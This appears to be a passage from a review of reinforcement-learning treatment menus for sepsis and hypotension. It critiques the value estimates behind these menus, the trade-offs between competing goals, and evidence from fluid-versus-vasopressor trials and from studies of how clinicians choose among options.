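Taken at face value, the reported standard errors clearly separate the set from the best policy. The gap is 7.3 points on one estimator and 2.5 on the other, and the standard errors of these gaps would be only 0.94 and 0.55 even if the errors in the two values were perfectly negatively correlated. Only the weighted estimates make the two near-equivalent at the 5% margin.

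### Why the absolute values are doubtful

If the estimates for the best policy were right, changing the doses of two familiar treatments would prevent about 70% of deaths. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* also used doubly robust estimates but found a smaller benefit. The best of its seven learned policies had an estimated mortality of 11.3%, compared with 14.5% for clinicians, and two of the seven were worse than clinicians.

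It is also unclear whether the evaluation discounted rewards. Tang and colleagues trained their policies with γ = 0.99, and survivors spent an average of 57 hours in intensive care, or about 14 intervals. If the evaluation used the same discount, a typical survivor would score about 88. Even if every patient survived, the policies could then reach the estimated values of 91.6 and 92.2 only if stays became much shorter. The clinicians' value of 73.1 matches their patients' mortality so closely that the researchers probably did not discount it, and they may not have discounted the other values.

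The paper gives an effective sample size of 2,801 out of 4,189 test patients, but this figure is only a count of usable patients and doesn't reflect how uneven their weights are. Suppose the policy assigns 99% probability to the recommended dose and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other 24, so that each has a probability of about 0.0004. If clinicians gave one of these 24 doses with probability 0.2, the weight of a patient who received it is multiplied by about 0.002. That patient still counts as usable but contributes almost nothing to the estimate.

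The standard errors come from resampling the test patients, so they leave out errors in the learned policies and in the grouping of patients into states. The estimated gap between the set and the best policy is probably more reliable than either value alone, because some errors affect both values. But the gap is three times as large under one estimator as under the other.

### When everything and nothing look alike

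Most of the groupings look sensible. When the best treatment was fluid alone, the menus often included similar volumes of fluid. When it was a vasopressor with little fluid, they often included similar vasopressor doses. The exception is the pairing, mentioned earlier, of very high doses of both treatments with no dose of either. Tang and colleagues attribute this pairing to how ill such patients are.

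The margin itself makes this explanation less convincing. In a state with a best value of 20, which means a mortality of 40%, a 5% margin allows a loss of only 1 point, or half a percentage point of mortality. If the best value is −20, the threshold becomes −19, and not even the best dose passes. As the algorithm is described, then, the two extremes can share a menu only where the program expects at least half of patients to survive. Those patients are very ill, but their cases are not hopeless. (The program's values may be too optimistic, in which case some of these patients were sicker than they appear.)

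Coarse states could produce the same pairing. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, explain that healthier patients receive less treatment and still do better, so a program that groups them with sicker patients will learn to undertreat the sicker ones. Here is an invented example of one state that mixes two kinds of patient:

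| Patients in the state | Treatment received | Mortality | Mortality if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 moderately ill | None | 30% | 30% |
| 50 severely ill | Highest doses | 30% | 60% |

The program estimates 30% mortality with either option and lists them as near-equivalent. For a severely ill patient, choosing "no treatment" from that list would double the risk of death.

Liu and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their data. The estimated value of the clinicians' treatment did not differ significantly from that of a policy that always gave no vasopressor and the least fluid. To reduce the bias, they gave more weight to measurements related to treatment and outcome before grouping patients into states. Within each state, patients with and without septic shock then had more similar vasopressor doses, though some differences remained.

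Finer states cannot help if the relevant facts are missing from the records. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons the records only partly capture. For example, some patients who received no treatment may have been in comfort care. Their deaths would make "no treatment" look as bad as the highest doses, even if it would be safe for others.

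Chance is another possible cause, because a dose can qualify with only five appearances, all of which could come from one patient. Even with five separate patients, three deaths would be consistent with a true mortality anywhere from 15% to 95%.

Researchers could narrow down the cause by grouping the affected states by severity and reading the charts of patients at both extremes. Until they do, a menu should not present this pair as equally good.

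### Why sicker patients had fewer options

Tang and colleagues sorted the states into quarters by their best value and found that sicker states had fewer options on average. They suggest that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. That is plausible, but the margin shrinks as the best value falls, so sicker states would have fewer options even if the choice of treatment mattered equally for every patient.

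The size of this effect depends on how the designer scores survival and death:

| Best achievable mortality | Extra mortality allowed, scoring +100 and −100 | Extra mortality allowed, scoring 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.25 points | 4.75 points |
| 40% | 0.5 points | 3 points |

Both scoring methods rank policies identically when there is no discounting. But switching from one to the other gives the sicker patient six times as much room for alternatives at the same 5% margin. Clinicians therefore can't reliably judge how much the choice matters from the number of options on the screen.

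### Dose ranges with bootstrap bounds

Liu and colleagues also show clinicians several doses, but they choose them by statistical uncertainty instead of a margin. They used 21,189 intensive care stays, 200 states and 30 dose combinations, and proceeded as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of patients from the records, allowing repeats. This is called a bootstrap sample.
2. Use the sample to estimate the value of every dose combination in every state.
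3. Repeat this 100 times, so that each combination has 100 estimated values.
4. In each state, recommend the combination with the highest value, and reject any whose values are significantly lower.

The display plots the clinicians' doses over time against coloured bands. Green marks accepted doses, red marks rejected ones, and blue marks doses that do not appear in the records for that state. The blue band is a good idea because it separates doses that look worse from doses with no data.

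The test cannot distinguish accepted doses from the recommended dose, but that does not show they are equivalent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about the recommended dose widens the range of options, yet they also describe accepted doses as "comparable in value", a stronger claim than the test supports.

The test also rejects too many doses because it treats the 100 bootstrap values as if they were independent observations. Suppose two doses have estimated values of 0.70 and 0.62 on a scale from −1 to +1, each with a standard error of 0.10. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.20 to 0.36, so either dose could be better. But a test that compares 100 bootstrap values for each dose will usually find a highly significant difference.

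Liu and colleagues report that their program classified 69.9% of clinicians' doses as suboptimal with 99% confidence, but that confidence is not justified. A better test would subtract one dose's value from the other's within each bootstrap sample and check how often the difference changes sign. Even a correct test would account only for sampling error. As Liu and colleagues recognise, bootstrap bounds do not show bias in the records, and a clinician who has information the program lacks may get better results than the estimates suggest.

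The accepted doses also changed with the goal. When the researchers added a reward for reducing a patient's predicted risk of death over each four-hour interval, the average recommended fluid volume fell from 485 to 419 ml. The share of clinicians' doses that the program rejected fell to 64.0%.

### Three goals and 19 decision regions

In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues expanded the 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues and examined the effect of the goal more directly. They trained three policies on the same records of patients with low blood pressure. The first was rewarded for higher mean arterial pressure, the second for treatments followed by fewer deaths, and the third only for survival at 30 days.

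As in 2021, the policies make recommendations only at *decision points*, where clinicians gave similar patients different treatments. To judge similarity, the program learns which measurements best predict clinicians' choices and uses them to score pairs of patient-hours from 0 to 1. Pairs scoring 0.95 or more count as similar.

The program then groups decision points into regions. It splits a region if patients who received different treatments also had very different measurements. It also splits a region that patients often leave and re-enter within three steps, because a policy learned from such loops could postpone the outcome indefinitely. This left 19 regions from 102,844 patient-hours with low blood pressure. Outside these regions, the policy follows usual practice.

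The three policies largely agreed, but they differed in region 2, where patients had borderline low blood pressure and otherwise reassuring measurements. The blood pressure policy, like most clinicians, favoured vasopressors with or without fluids, while the other two favoured no treatment. The researchers suggest that clinicians may be reacting to the blood pressure reading alone.

Regions 17 and 18 contain the patients with the lowest blood pressure. In these regions, the policies trained to raise blood pressure and to reduce mortality both recommended no treatment, while clinicians were divided. The researchers suggest that any treatment probably leads to a poor outcome in these patients. This resembles the everything-or-nothing result in sepsis, and the same rival explanations apply.

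The study's method may add a further bias. It combines all the treatments a patient receives during one visit to a region into a single action, so fluids followed by vasopressors count as "both". Patients who recover slowly may stay in a region longer and receive more treatments, which would make combined treatment look less effective than it is. Because the method discards the order of treatments, the study also cannot show which should come first.

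The researchers read the notes of 50 patients whose treatment differed from the program's recommendation. The notes contained general plans, such as weaning a patient off vasopressors, but no reasons for specific treatments. Chart review may therefore not show why clinicians chose differently, which makes it a weaker safeguard against hidden confounding.

The policies' estimated scores were −0.30 for survival, −0.44 for blood pressure and −0.48 for the probability of death, compared with −0.67 for current practice. All three policies had scored about the same in the 2021 version, but the later scores do not support calling them equal. Each score combines blood pressure with mortality, so it does not show how well a policy meets either goal alone.

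### Survival against length of stay

Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, let the user set the balance between goals. Their programs take a weight $w$ along with the patient's state and try to maximise

$$w\times\text{survival score}+(1-w)\times\text{short-stay score}$$

One trained program can then provide a policy for any weight. Ideally these policies lie on the *Pareto frontier*, where a better result on one goal means a worse result on another. Bansal and Sharma compared three such programs with three ordinary ones, using MIMIC-IV records and 11 weights.

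At equal weights, the two evaluation methods gave opposite rankings for Adaptive CPQL, one of the adjustable programs, and a program that imitates clinicians. Reweighting past patients gave Adaptive CPQL a score of 0.874 and the imitation program 0.475, while fitted Q evaluation gave them 0.255 and 0.565.

The reweighted estimates were also least precise when survival counted most, so a clinician who prioritised survival would be relying on the weakest estimates. For Bansal and Sharma's preferred program, a version of a Decision Transformer, the confidence interval was 0.015 wide when only length of stay counted and 0.621 wide when only survival counted.

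Blended scores can also hide what a patient would give up. The imitation program follows the same policy at every weight, so its score of 0.475 at equal weights is the average of its scores on the two goals, 0.904 for short stays and 0.045 for survival. A policy that scored 0.475 on both goals would get the same score at equal weights. Bansal and Sharma conclude that their favoured program learned a range of policies along the Pareto frontier, but they report only blended scores, which do not show how survival and length of stay change as the weight changes.

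### Labelling trade-offs

A menu can contain treatments that are nearly equal and treatments that sacrifice one goal for another. Lizotte and Laber give an example with four treatments scored on two goals, which could be symptom relief and freedom from side effects:

| Treatment | Symptom relief | Freedom from side effects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| D | 4.6 | 4.6 |

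A program that adds up weighted scores will always choose A or B, because at equal weights they score 5 and C scores 4.9. It would never offer the moderate treatments, though many patients might prefer them. If clinicians agree that differences below 0.5 do not matter, C and D are near-equivalent, and cost or an allergy can reasonably decide between them. The choice between A and B depends instead on how much the patient minds symptoms and side effects.

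Lizotte and Laber propose removing a treatment only if another is at least as good on every goal and meaningfully better on at least one. They also propose a warning for a treatment that gains a trivial amount on one goal but loses a meaningful amount on another. With the same 0.5 threshold, a treatment scoring 3 and 5.2 would get a warning when compared with C, because it loses 1.9 points on one goal and gains only 0.3 on the other.

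Lizotte and Laber applied this method to a trial of drugs for schizophrenia with 1,460 patients. For much of the patient population, olanzapine did better on symptoms and ziprasidone did better on weight. With a threshold of 2.5 points on each goal, and after removing treatments with warnings, the menus contained an average of 4.3 of the five drugs. A list that long is little help unless it also shows each drug's likely effect on symptoms and weight, so they recommend displaying the expected result for each goal separately.

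If a screen shows such options as equal, a clinician may choose the most convenient one and unknowingly decide what the patient should give up. With enough patients, researchers could learn which of two treatments is better when current data can't distinguish them. But if the treatments involve a real trade-off, more data would only measure it more precisely, and the clinician would still have to choose.

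The label should also make clear whose interests are at stake. A patient can weigh symptoms against weight gain because both affect them. A shorter stay also frees a bed for someone else, so a family should know if an option shortens the stay but raises the risk of death. Blood pressure matters mainly as a sign of how the patient is doing, so in region 2 a fair label for a vasopressor would be "likely to raise blood pressure; effect on survival uncertain".

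Scoring policies on only one goal can hide a conflict between goals. In the study by Romero-Hernández and Camara, both sedation policies were associated with less pain, but they had opposite associations with mortality. A menu based on pain alone could have presented them as interchangeable.

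## Randomised trials of fluids first against vasopressors first

A randomised trial avoids the hidden confounding that can bias estimates from hospital records, because chance decides who receives which treatment. Since 2022, three large trials have compared giving less fluid with giving more, and two of them also started vasopressors earlier in the low-fluid group. These strategies resemble the fluids-first and vasopressors-first policies that clinicians might be offered, so the trials can help check whether such policies have similar value.

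### How far the treatments differed

*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports the ARISE FLUIDS trial, which randomised 1,000 adults at 51 sites in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. The patients had come to emergency departments with septic shock, their lactate was raised, and their blood pressure was still low after at least a litre of fluid.

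In the vasopressor group, clinicians started a vasopressor at once and gave more fluid only in 250 ml boluses, for signs such as persistently poor circulation. In the fluids group, they gave as much as one more litre of fluid, then 500 ml boluses as needed, and started a vasopressor if fluid did not restore the blood pressure. Clinicians in both groups followed the assigned strategy for 6 to 24 hours and then returned to usual care.

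The treatments differed less than the groups' names suggest. Over 24 hours the vasopressor group received a median of 1.1 litres of fluid and the fluids group 2.2 litres, but both had already received about 1.5 litres. In the vasopressor group, 86.5% of patients received vasopressors, starting a median of 0.4 hours after randomisation, compared with 67.6% and 1.4 hours in the fluids group. St Emlyns' *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial* (2026), a commentary written with the chief investigator of a similar British trial, argues that ARISE FLUIDS mainly tested restricting fluid. The overlap in treatment makes similar outcomes more likely, regardless of the treatments' effects.

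Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*, report a larger contrast. Their trial, CLOVERS, randomised 1,563 patients at 60 US centres. In the first 24 hours, 59% of the low-fluid group received vasopressors, compared with 37% of the high-fluid group. They had planned to enrol 2,320 patients, but the monitoring board recommended stopping early because the groups' outcomes were so similar.

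The third trial, CLASSIC, tested fluid restriction in patients already in intensive care (Meyhoff, Hjortrup and colleagues, 2022, *Restriction of Intravenous Fluid in ICU Patients with Septic Shock*). The table compares deaths within 90 days in all three trials. A positive difference means more deaths with less fluid.

| Trial | Median fluid, low v high | Deaths, low v high | Difference in points (95% interval) |
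|---|---|---|---|
| ARISE FLUIDS | 1.1 v 2.2 litres in 24 hours | 16.4% v 14.4% | 2.0 (−2.5 to 6.6) |
| CLOVERS | 1.3 v 3.4 litres in 24 hours | 22.4% v 21.9% | 0.5 (−3.6 to 4.7) |
| CLASSIC | 1.8 v 3.8 litres in intensive care | 42.3% v 42.1% | 0.1 (−4.7 to 4.9) |

The ARISE FLUIDS paper gives a relative risk (1.14, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.54) rather than a difference, so the difference here is a simple calculation from the numbers of deaths.

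### What the intervals exclude

The main outcome in ARISE FLUIDS was days alive and out of hospital over 90 days, counted as zero for anyone who died. The median was 76 days in both groups, a difference of 0.0 with an interval of −2.7 to 2.7. Peake and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 7 days, and the interval excludes a difference that large. If clinicians had agreed beforehand that differences under 3 days did not matter, the result would also have shown equivalence on this outcome. But the trial was designed to test whether early vasopressors were better, and failing to find superiority does not by itself establish equivalence.

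Equal medians are also weak evidence about deaths. The vasopressor group had ten more deaths than the fluids group. If those ten patients would otherwise have had 76 days each, their deaths lowered the group's mean by about 1.6 days. The median is the middle value, so ten deaths among 481 patients can move it by at most about ten places in the ranking.

Clinicians who reviewed the paper by Peake and colleagues for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal disagreed about what it showed. An infectious disease specialist suggested that the debate could be put aside. An intensive care specialist doubted that the strategies were equivalent, given the deaths, and this doubt is justified because the interval includes 6.6 more deaths per 100 patients with early vasopressors. Another intensive care specialist argued that starting with fluids may offer a substantially better chance of survival, but this goes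 too far because the interval also includes 2.5 fewer deaths per 100 patients with early vasopressors.

In CLOVERS, the main outcome was death before discharge home by day 90, which occurred in 14.0% of the low-fluid group and 14.9% of the high-fluid group, a difference of −0.9 points (interval −4.4 to 2.6). The interval only just excludes the 4.5-point reduction that Shapiro and colleagues designed the trial to detect. When they counted all deaths by day 90, including those after discharge, the small difference favoured the high-fluid group. Chance could easily explain either difference, but a program that ranked policies by their point estimates would reverse its ranking depending on which deaths it counted.

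None of these trials shows equivalence within the 2-point margin used earlier. For the main outcome in CLOVERS, the 90% interval runs from about −3.8 to 2.0 points, so early vasopressors could prevent more than 2 deaths per 100 patients. A rough pooling of 90-day deaths in CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS gives 1.2 more deaths per 100 with early vasopressors, with a 90% interval of −1.4 to 3.8. This makes a large survival benefit from early vasopressors unlikely but does not rule out more than 2 extra deaths per 100.

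Sivapalan, Meyhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Restrictive versus standard IV fluid therapy in adult ICU patients*, expressed the uncertainty in CLASSIC more directly. They had set 2 percentage points in advance as the smallest important difference in mortality. Their Bayesian analysis gave a 56% probability that the true difference was smaller than that, a 20% probability that restricting fluid reduced mortality by at least 2 points, and a 24% probability that it raised mortality by at least 2 points. The probability of an important difference in either direction was therefore 44%, which a clinician told only that the trial found "no difference" would not guess.

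CLOVERS had about 780 patients per group, far fewer than the roughly 5,200 needed to show equivalence within 2 percentage points, according to the earlier calculation. But its confidence interval does not depend on a model of how clinicians chose treatments.

### Side effects outside the main outcome

In ARISE FLUIDS, clinicians reported pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) in 3 patients (0.6%) in the vasopressor group and 24 (5.0%) in the fluids group. Part of this gap may come from reporting. The SGEM (2026), an emergency medicine podcast, points out that the treating clinicians knew which treatment each patient had received and judged whether it had caused the oedema. A clinician who has just given two litres of fluid may be quicker to look for oedema.

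Other evidence suggests that some of the difference is real. *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock* describes CENSER, a double-blind trial that found less pulmonary oedema with an early low dose of norepinephrine, a vasopressor. However, the oedema in ARISE FLUIDS did not lead to more use of ventilators, which 15.4% of the vasopressor group and 15.1% of the fluids group needed.

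In ARISE FLUIDS, early vasopressors also led to more intensive care admissions (76.5% of patients compared with 67.8%). The gap in CLOVERS was similar, at 8.1 percentage points. For every 100 patients in ARISE FLUIDS, early vasopressors meant about four fewer reported cases of pulmonary oedema and about nine more intensive care admissions.

These differences are a good reason to offer both strategies. A clinician worried about a patient's lungs may prefer early vasopressors, while one in a hospital with no free intensive care beds may prefer to try fluid first. The differences are also a reason not to call the strategies the same. MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, an announcement from the institute that coordinated the trial in New Zealand, states that outcomes were "the same" under both approaches, then reports the difference in fluid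 on the lungs. A fairer summary for a clinician's screen would be "Time out of hospital was similar. With vasopressors first, less fluid on the lungs was reported, but there were more intensive care admissions. The effect on survival is uncertain."

A program rewarded only for days out of hospital would miss these differences and could also miss lasting disability. Jorda, Gelbenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of an early restrictive versus liberal fluid strategy*, followed up some of the CLOVERS patients and found no difference in thinking, disability, mobility or quality of life at 6 or 12 months. This is reassuring, though they lost contact with 196 of the 898 people in the follow-up study. The ARISE FLUIDS researchers plan to report disability and quality of life separately.

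### Equal averages, unequal patients

Two policies can have exactly the same average value and still be very different for each patient. Suppose the population divides into two equal halves with these survival probabilities:

| | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Policy B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Better policy for each patient | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

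A large enough trial would correctly show that A and B are equivalent on average, even though the choice between them changes every patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points.

Whether a program should offer both A and B depends on who can tell the two halves of patients apart. If the records show which half a patient is in, the program should offer neither, because it can learn a third policy that gives each half the better treatment. If only the clinician can tell, offering both policies is valuable. A clinician who picks correctly for three patients in four would achieve an average survival of 0.85. If nobody can tell, average survival stays at 0.80.

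Shah, Talisa and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in the Effect of Early Goal-Directed Therapy for Septic Shock*, reanalysed two older sepsis trials that had compared usual care with a protocol that steers treatment towards fixed targets. They trained a model on patients from some of the hospitals to predict who would benefit from the protocol, then tested it on patients from the others. Among the fifth of patients with the worst predicted response, mortality was 8 percentage points higher under the protocol than under usual care, with an interval from 19 points higher to 4 points lower. Among the fifth with the best predicted response, it was 12 points lower, with an interval from 1 to 23 points lower.

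Blood albumin contributed most to the predictions. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* cautions that these findings need testing in new patients. The findings concern a different treatment choice from fluids or vasopressors first, but they show that a choice can matter even when the average difference is small.

### What subgroup analyses can show

A trial needs far more patients to detect such a pattern than to compare averages. Suppose a trial splits $N$ patients equally between two treatments, and each patient's outcome has variance $\sigma^2$. If $D$ is the overall difference, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the differences in two equal halves of the population, then

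$$\text{Var}(D)=\frac{4\sigma^2}{N},\qquad \text{Var}(D_1-D_2)=\frac{16\sigma^2}{N}$$

The comparison between halves therefore has an interval twice as wide as the overall result, and matching the overall precision would take four times as many patients. In CLOVERS, the interval of about ±3.5 points would become ±7. If early vasopressors reduced mortality by 2 points in one half and raised it by 2 in the other, a trial of that size would detect the difference only about one time in five. This also assumes that the researchers divided the patients by the right characteristic. If the effect depended on albumin and they compared men with women, they would probably find no difference.

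Peake and colleagues found no clear differences in subgroups defined by age, sex, lactate, severity of illness, source of infection or earlier fluid. But for patients with a lactate of at least 3 mmol/l, the interval extended 6.9 days in one direction and 1.6 in the other, so a moderate effect remains possible. According to Critical Care Reviews, the paper does not report tests of whether the effect differed between subgroups.

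In CLOVERS, 73 patients had end-stage kidney disease. Their mortality was 20.2 percentage points lower with less fluid, but the interval ran from 41.9 points lower to 1.5 points higher. A later analysis, *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*, covered a broader group of patients with poor kidney function. The research digest JournalFeed reports their 90-day mortality as 21.7% with less fluid and 39.4% with more.

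This result is plausible, since failing kidneys cannot easily remove excess fluid, but it comes from a group that researchers chose after the trial. CLOVERS had already compared patients on 11 characteristics. With 11 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result is $1-0.95^{11}$, or 43%. Researchers should test this result in a new trial of patients with kidney disease before a program treats it as a rule.

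The trials' results also differ on whether earlier fluid affects how the strategies compare. In CLASSIC, Sivapalan and colleagues found a 97% probability that restricting fluid did relatively better in patients who had already received more. ARISE FLUIDS found almost no difference between strategies in patients above or below 1.5 litres of earlier fluid. But it excluded anyone given more than 2 litres, so it could not test restriction in the patients for whom it might matter most.

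### From trial strategies to learned policies

The trials tested fixed strategies that clinicians began early. In ARISE FLUIDS, patients were randomised a median of 2.1 hours after arrival, and in CLOVERS, 92% of patients were in an emergency department when they enrolled. The SODA-RL policies recommend treatment for up to 72 hours of intensive care. Because the trials tested the first day's treatment, they cannot show whether fluids and vasopressors are interchangeable on the third day.

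Studies also differ in what they mean by "vasopressors first". *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* lists studies that counted a vasopressor as early if it started within one hour of the first fluid bolus, within three hours of the onset of shock, or before the patient reached hospital. None of SODA-RL's three featured policies matches any of these definitions, so the trials' results cannot be applied to its collection of policies.

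The trials also selected their patients. Of 2,080 eligible patients in ARISE FLUIDS, only 1,000 entered the trial, and clinicians could exclude anyone they considered unsuitable for either strategy. Those left out included patients already on restricted fluids, for example because of heart failure. The results therefore apply to patients for whom clinicians thought both options reasonable. A program that offered both options for every patient with low blood pressure would go well beyond this evidence.

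Both strategies in ARISE FLUIDS let clinicians choose the vasopressor, the dose and the target blood pressure, so each worked like a set-valued policy. The outcomes reflect the choices clinicians made within those limits, so evaluating the strategies does not require an assumed choice function, as evaluating a set-valued policy from records does.

The trials also make some of the gains estimated from records harder to believe. Tang and colleagues' doubly robust estimates implied that their best sepsis policy would cut mortality by about 9 points. In the trials, large changes in fluid and earlier vasopressors produced differences in 90-day mortality of 2 points or less, and no interval extended as far as 7 points. A policy that adapts to each patient could do better than a fixed strategy, but a gain of 9 points would require patients to respond very differently to the same treatment, and the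 recorded measurements would have to predict those differences.

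## How people choose when given several options

Designers of treatment menus have mostly had to guess how clinicians will choose from them. Researchers have used physician surveys, computer games and simulated intensive care decisions to study how people choose from lists. The lists clearly affect what people choose, but it is much less certain that they improve the choice.

### One drug or several

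Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, mailed a case of osteoarthritis to family physicians in Ontario, and 287 replied. Each physician received one of two versions at random. In the first, they could start one new drug or none, and 72% chose to start it. In the second, they could start either of two drugs or neither, and only 53% chose to start one. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that some physicians found it hard to decide between the two drugs and so prescribed neither. They found similar effects among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about carotid artery surgery, and among 41 legislators deciding about hospital closures.

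The same effect could be dangerous in intensive care. A clinician who can't decide between fluids and a vasopressor may wait while the patient's blood pressure keeps falling.

In *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski repeated the osteoarthritis case with 190 physicians and found no difference between offering one drug and offering two. If half the physicians received each version, the study had a little under an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. The result is therefore fair evidence against an effect of that size, but the study could easily have missed a smaller one.

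Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found the opposite of the 1995 result. They randomised 402 US physicians to see either one suggested alternative to the current plan or at least two, and each physician decided on two cases. In an updated version of the osteoarthritis case, the current plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon, and each alternative added an anti-inflammatory drug to the referral. In the other, a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggested one to four anti-inflammatory drugs instead.

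Across both cases, physicians chose an alternative in 62.1% of decisions when they saw two or more alternatives, and in 44.0% when they saw one (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.09 to 3.30). The table gives this comparison for each case. Its intervals are simple calculations from the published percentages, and the 1995 interval assumes groups of equal size.

| Case | Started a drug, one offered | Started a drug, two or more offered | Difference in points (95% interval) |
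|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis, 1995 | 72% | 53% | −19 (−30 to −8) |
| Osteoarthritis, 2025 | 57.5% | 67.8% | 10 (1 to 20) |
| Back pain, 2025 | 30.5% | 56.4% | 26 (17 to 35) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the conflicting osteoarthritis results, because the two intervals do not overlap. Altinger and colleagues suggest that the results differ because physicians now know more about treating the condition and because their trial described each drug's dose and schedule more exactly. Their trial also told physicians to assume that all the options cost the same and that there was no single right answer. These instructions may have contributed to the difference, because they remove much of the reason to hesitate.

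The list itself may also have worked as advice. A physician who sees three anti-inflammatory drugs beside one opioid may reasonably take this as a hint to avoid the opioid. Altinger and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it in their trial.

Random choice explains only part of the result. A physician who picked at random would choose an alternative half the time when offered one and two-thirds of the time when offered two, a rise of 17 points. That could account for much of the 10-point rise in the osteoarthritis case. But in the back pain case, the share rose by 25 points among physicians who saw exactly two alternatives, which is more than it would have risen if every physician had picked at random.

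Offering more than two alternatives brought no clear further gain. In the back pain case, 55.2% of physicians chose an alternative when they saw two, 58.8% when they saw three and 55.2% when they saw four. Each group had fewer than 70 physicians, so the interval for the difference between two and four alternatives extends about 17 percentage points either way. The effects of two and four alternatives are therefore indistinguishable, but the trial did not show that they are equivalent.

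The two main groups also had different proportions of women, 58% among physicians who saw one alternative and 41% among those who saw more. Random assignment would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand trials. If men and women respond differently to such alerts, this imbalance could account for part of the effect.

The trial measured whether physicians changed the current plan, and the researchers had chosen drugs with similar risks and benefits. The results suggest that a longer list need not keep physicians from making a change when the options are about equal. The trial did not test whether physicians can find the better of two unequal treatments, which they would have to do when a program lists treatments because the data are weak.

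Which of these results applies in intensive care might depend on the wording on the screen, although neither experiment compared different labels. "Similar results expected" resembles the instructions that Altinger and colleagues gave, while "The records do not show which is better" leaves the clinician with a difficult choice and might cause the hesitation that Redelmeier and Shafir saw.

### Similar options, grouping and order

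Adding an option can also change how people choose among the others. Schwartz and Chapman (1999), in *Are More Options Always Better?*, found that adding a drug similar to one already offered shifted physicians' choices. This matters for set-valued policies because their menus often contain neighbouring doses. If a menu offers a small fluid bolus and a low dose of vasopressor, adding a slightly larger bolus might lead more or fewer clinicians to choose fluids, even though the patient and the evidence haven't changed.

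Grouping has a similar influence. Altinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which primary care physicians chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when the screen grouped them on one line and listed the milder ones separately. A designer who put all vasopressor doses on one line and gave each bolus size its own line could unintentionally steer clinicians towards fluids.

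Describing outcomes in more than one way may reduce the influence of wording. Roswarski gave physicians and psychology students a choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, and showed them the chances of survival over time as well as life expectancy. The wording still affected the students' choices, but it had no significant effect on the physicians'. A screen could show both the number of patients expected to survive and the number expected to die.

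The reported results of these experiments don't include the effect of changing only the order of the options, so there is no good evidence here on whether clinicians simply take the first treatment listed. Researchers could test this easily by showing the same options in random order and counting how often people choose the top one.

### Hints in a web game

Milani Fard and Pineau tested their set-valued policies on people in a game instead of a clinic, because studies with physicians are costly. Players moved around an edition of Wikipedia made for schools and tried to reach pages containing a target word. They could click any word on a page, and the program searched for that word together with a keyword from the page and opened one of the top eight results at random. Each player had ten attempts.

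The researchers sorted the pages into 20 topics, which served as states, and used 20 groups of keywords as actions. They estimated the effect of each action from 200,000 automated moves. The program gave some players hints by highlighting words from every action on the menu, with a margin of 10%. The table shows the average number of pages found.

| Target word | Computer alone | Player without hints | Player with hints | p-value for hints |
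|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

For the first three words, players with hints did better than the computer and outperformed players without hints by 15% to 36%. For "animal", the computer did much worse than people, and its hints made no significant difference. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest that hints help when the underlying model is good.

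This is encouraging, but it does not show that several hints are better than one. No group of players saw only the words from the single best action, so the gain could come from having any hint. The study also tried seven target words but had enough players to report only four. With a standard correction for four tests, only the result for "marriage" would remain significant.

### Limits in a wildfire game

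In the wildfire game that Straitouri and colleagues designed, players can choose only from the set. The screen shows a forest as a 10-by-10 grid. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, while fire may spread from the other burning tiles to their neighbours. The player tries to keep as many tiles as possible healthy. An AI trained on the game scores every possible move, and the program fades the tiles that the player may not select.

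The program scales the scores to between 0 and 1, adds a small random boost to every score except the best, and allows each move within ε of the best. If three burning tiles score 1.00, 0.93 and 0.60, and ε is 0.10, the player chooses between the first two. With ε near 0 the AI makes nearly all the decisions, and with ε at 1 the player may pick any burning tile.

To tune ε, which controls the width of the sets, the researchers prepared 400 games at each value, in steps of 0.01 up to 0.3 and 0.05 after that. Players did best with ε at about 0.1.

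They also designed a search that finds a good setting with fewer games:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 in half and have people play at the midpoints, 0.25 and 0.75.
2. Discard a half if its average score is far below the best one.
3. Split whatever remains, and test the new midpoints with more games than before.

The search works because the random boost makes average performance change gradually as ε changes, so the result at one setting helps predict the results at nearby settings. When the researchers tried the search on the recorded results, it came closer to the best setting than spreading the same number of games evenly over the range. One example run was allotted 30,000 games, and a hospital could not devote nearly that many courses of treatment to adjusting a menu.

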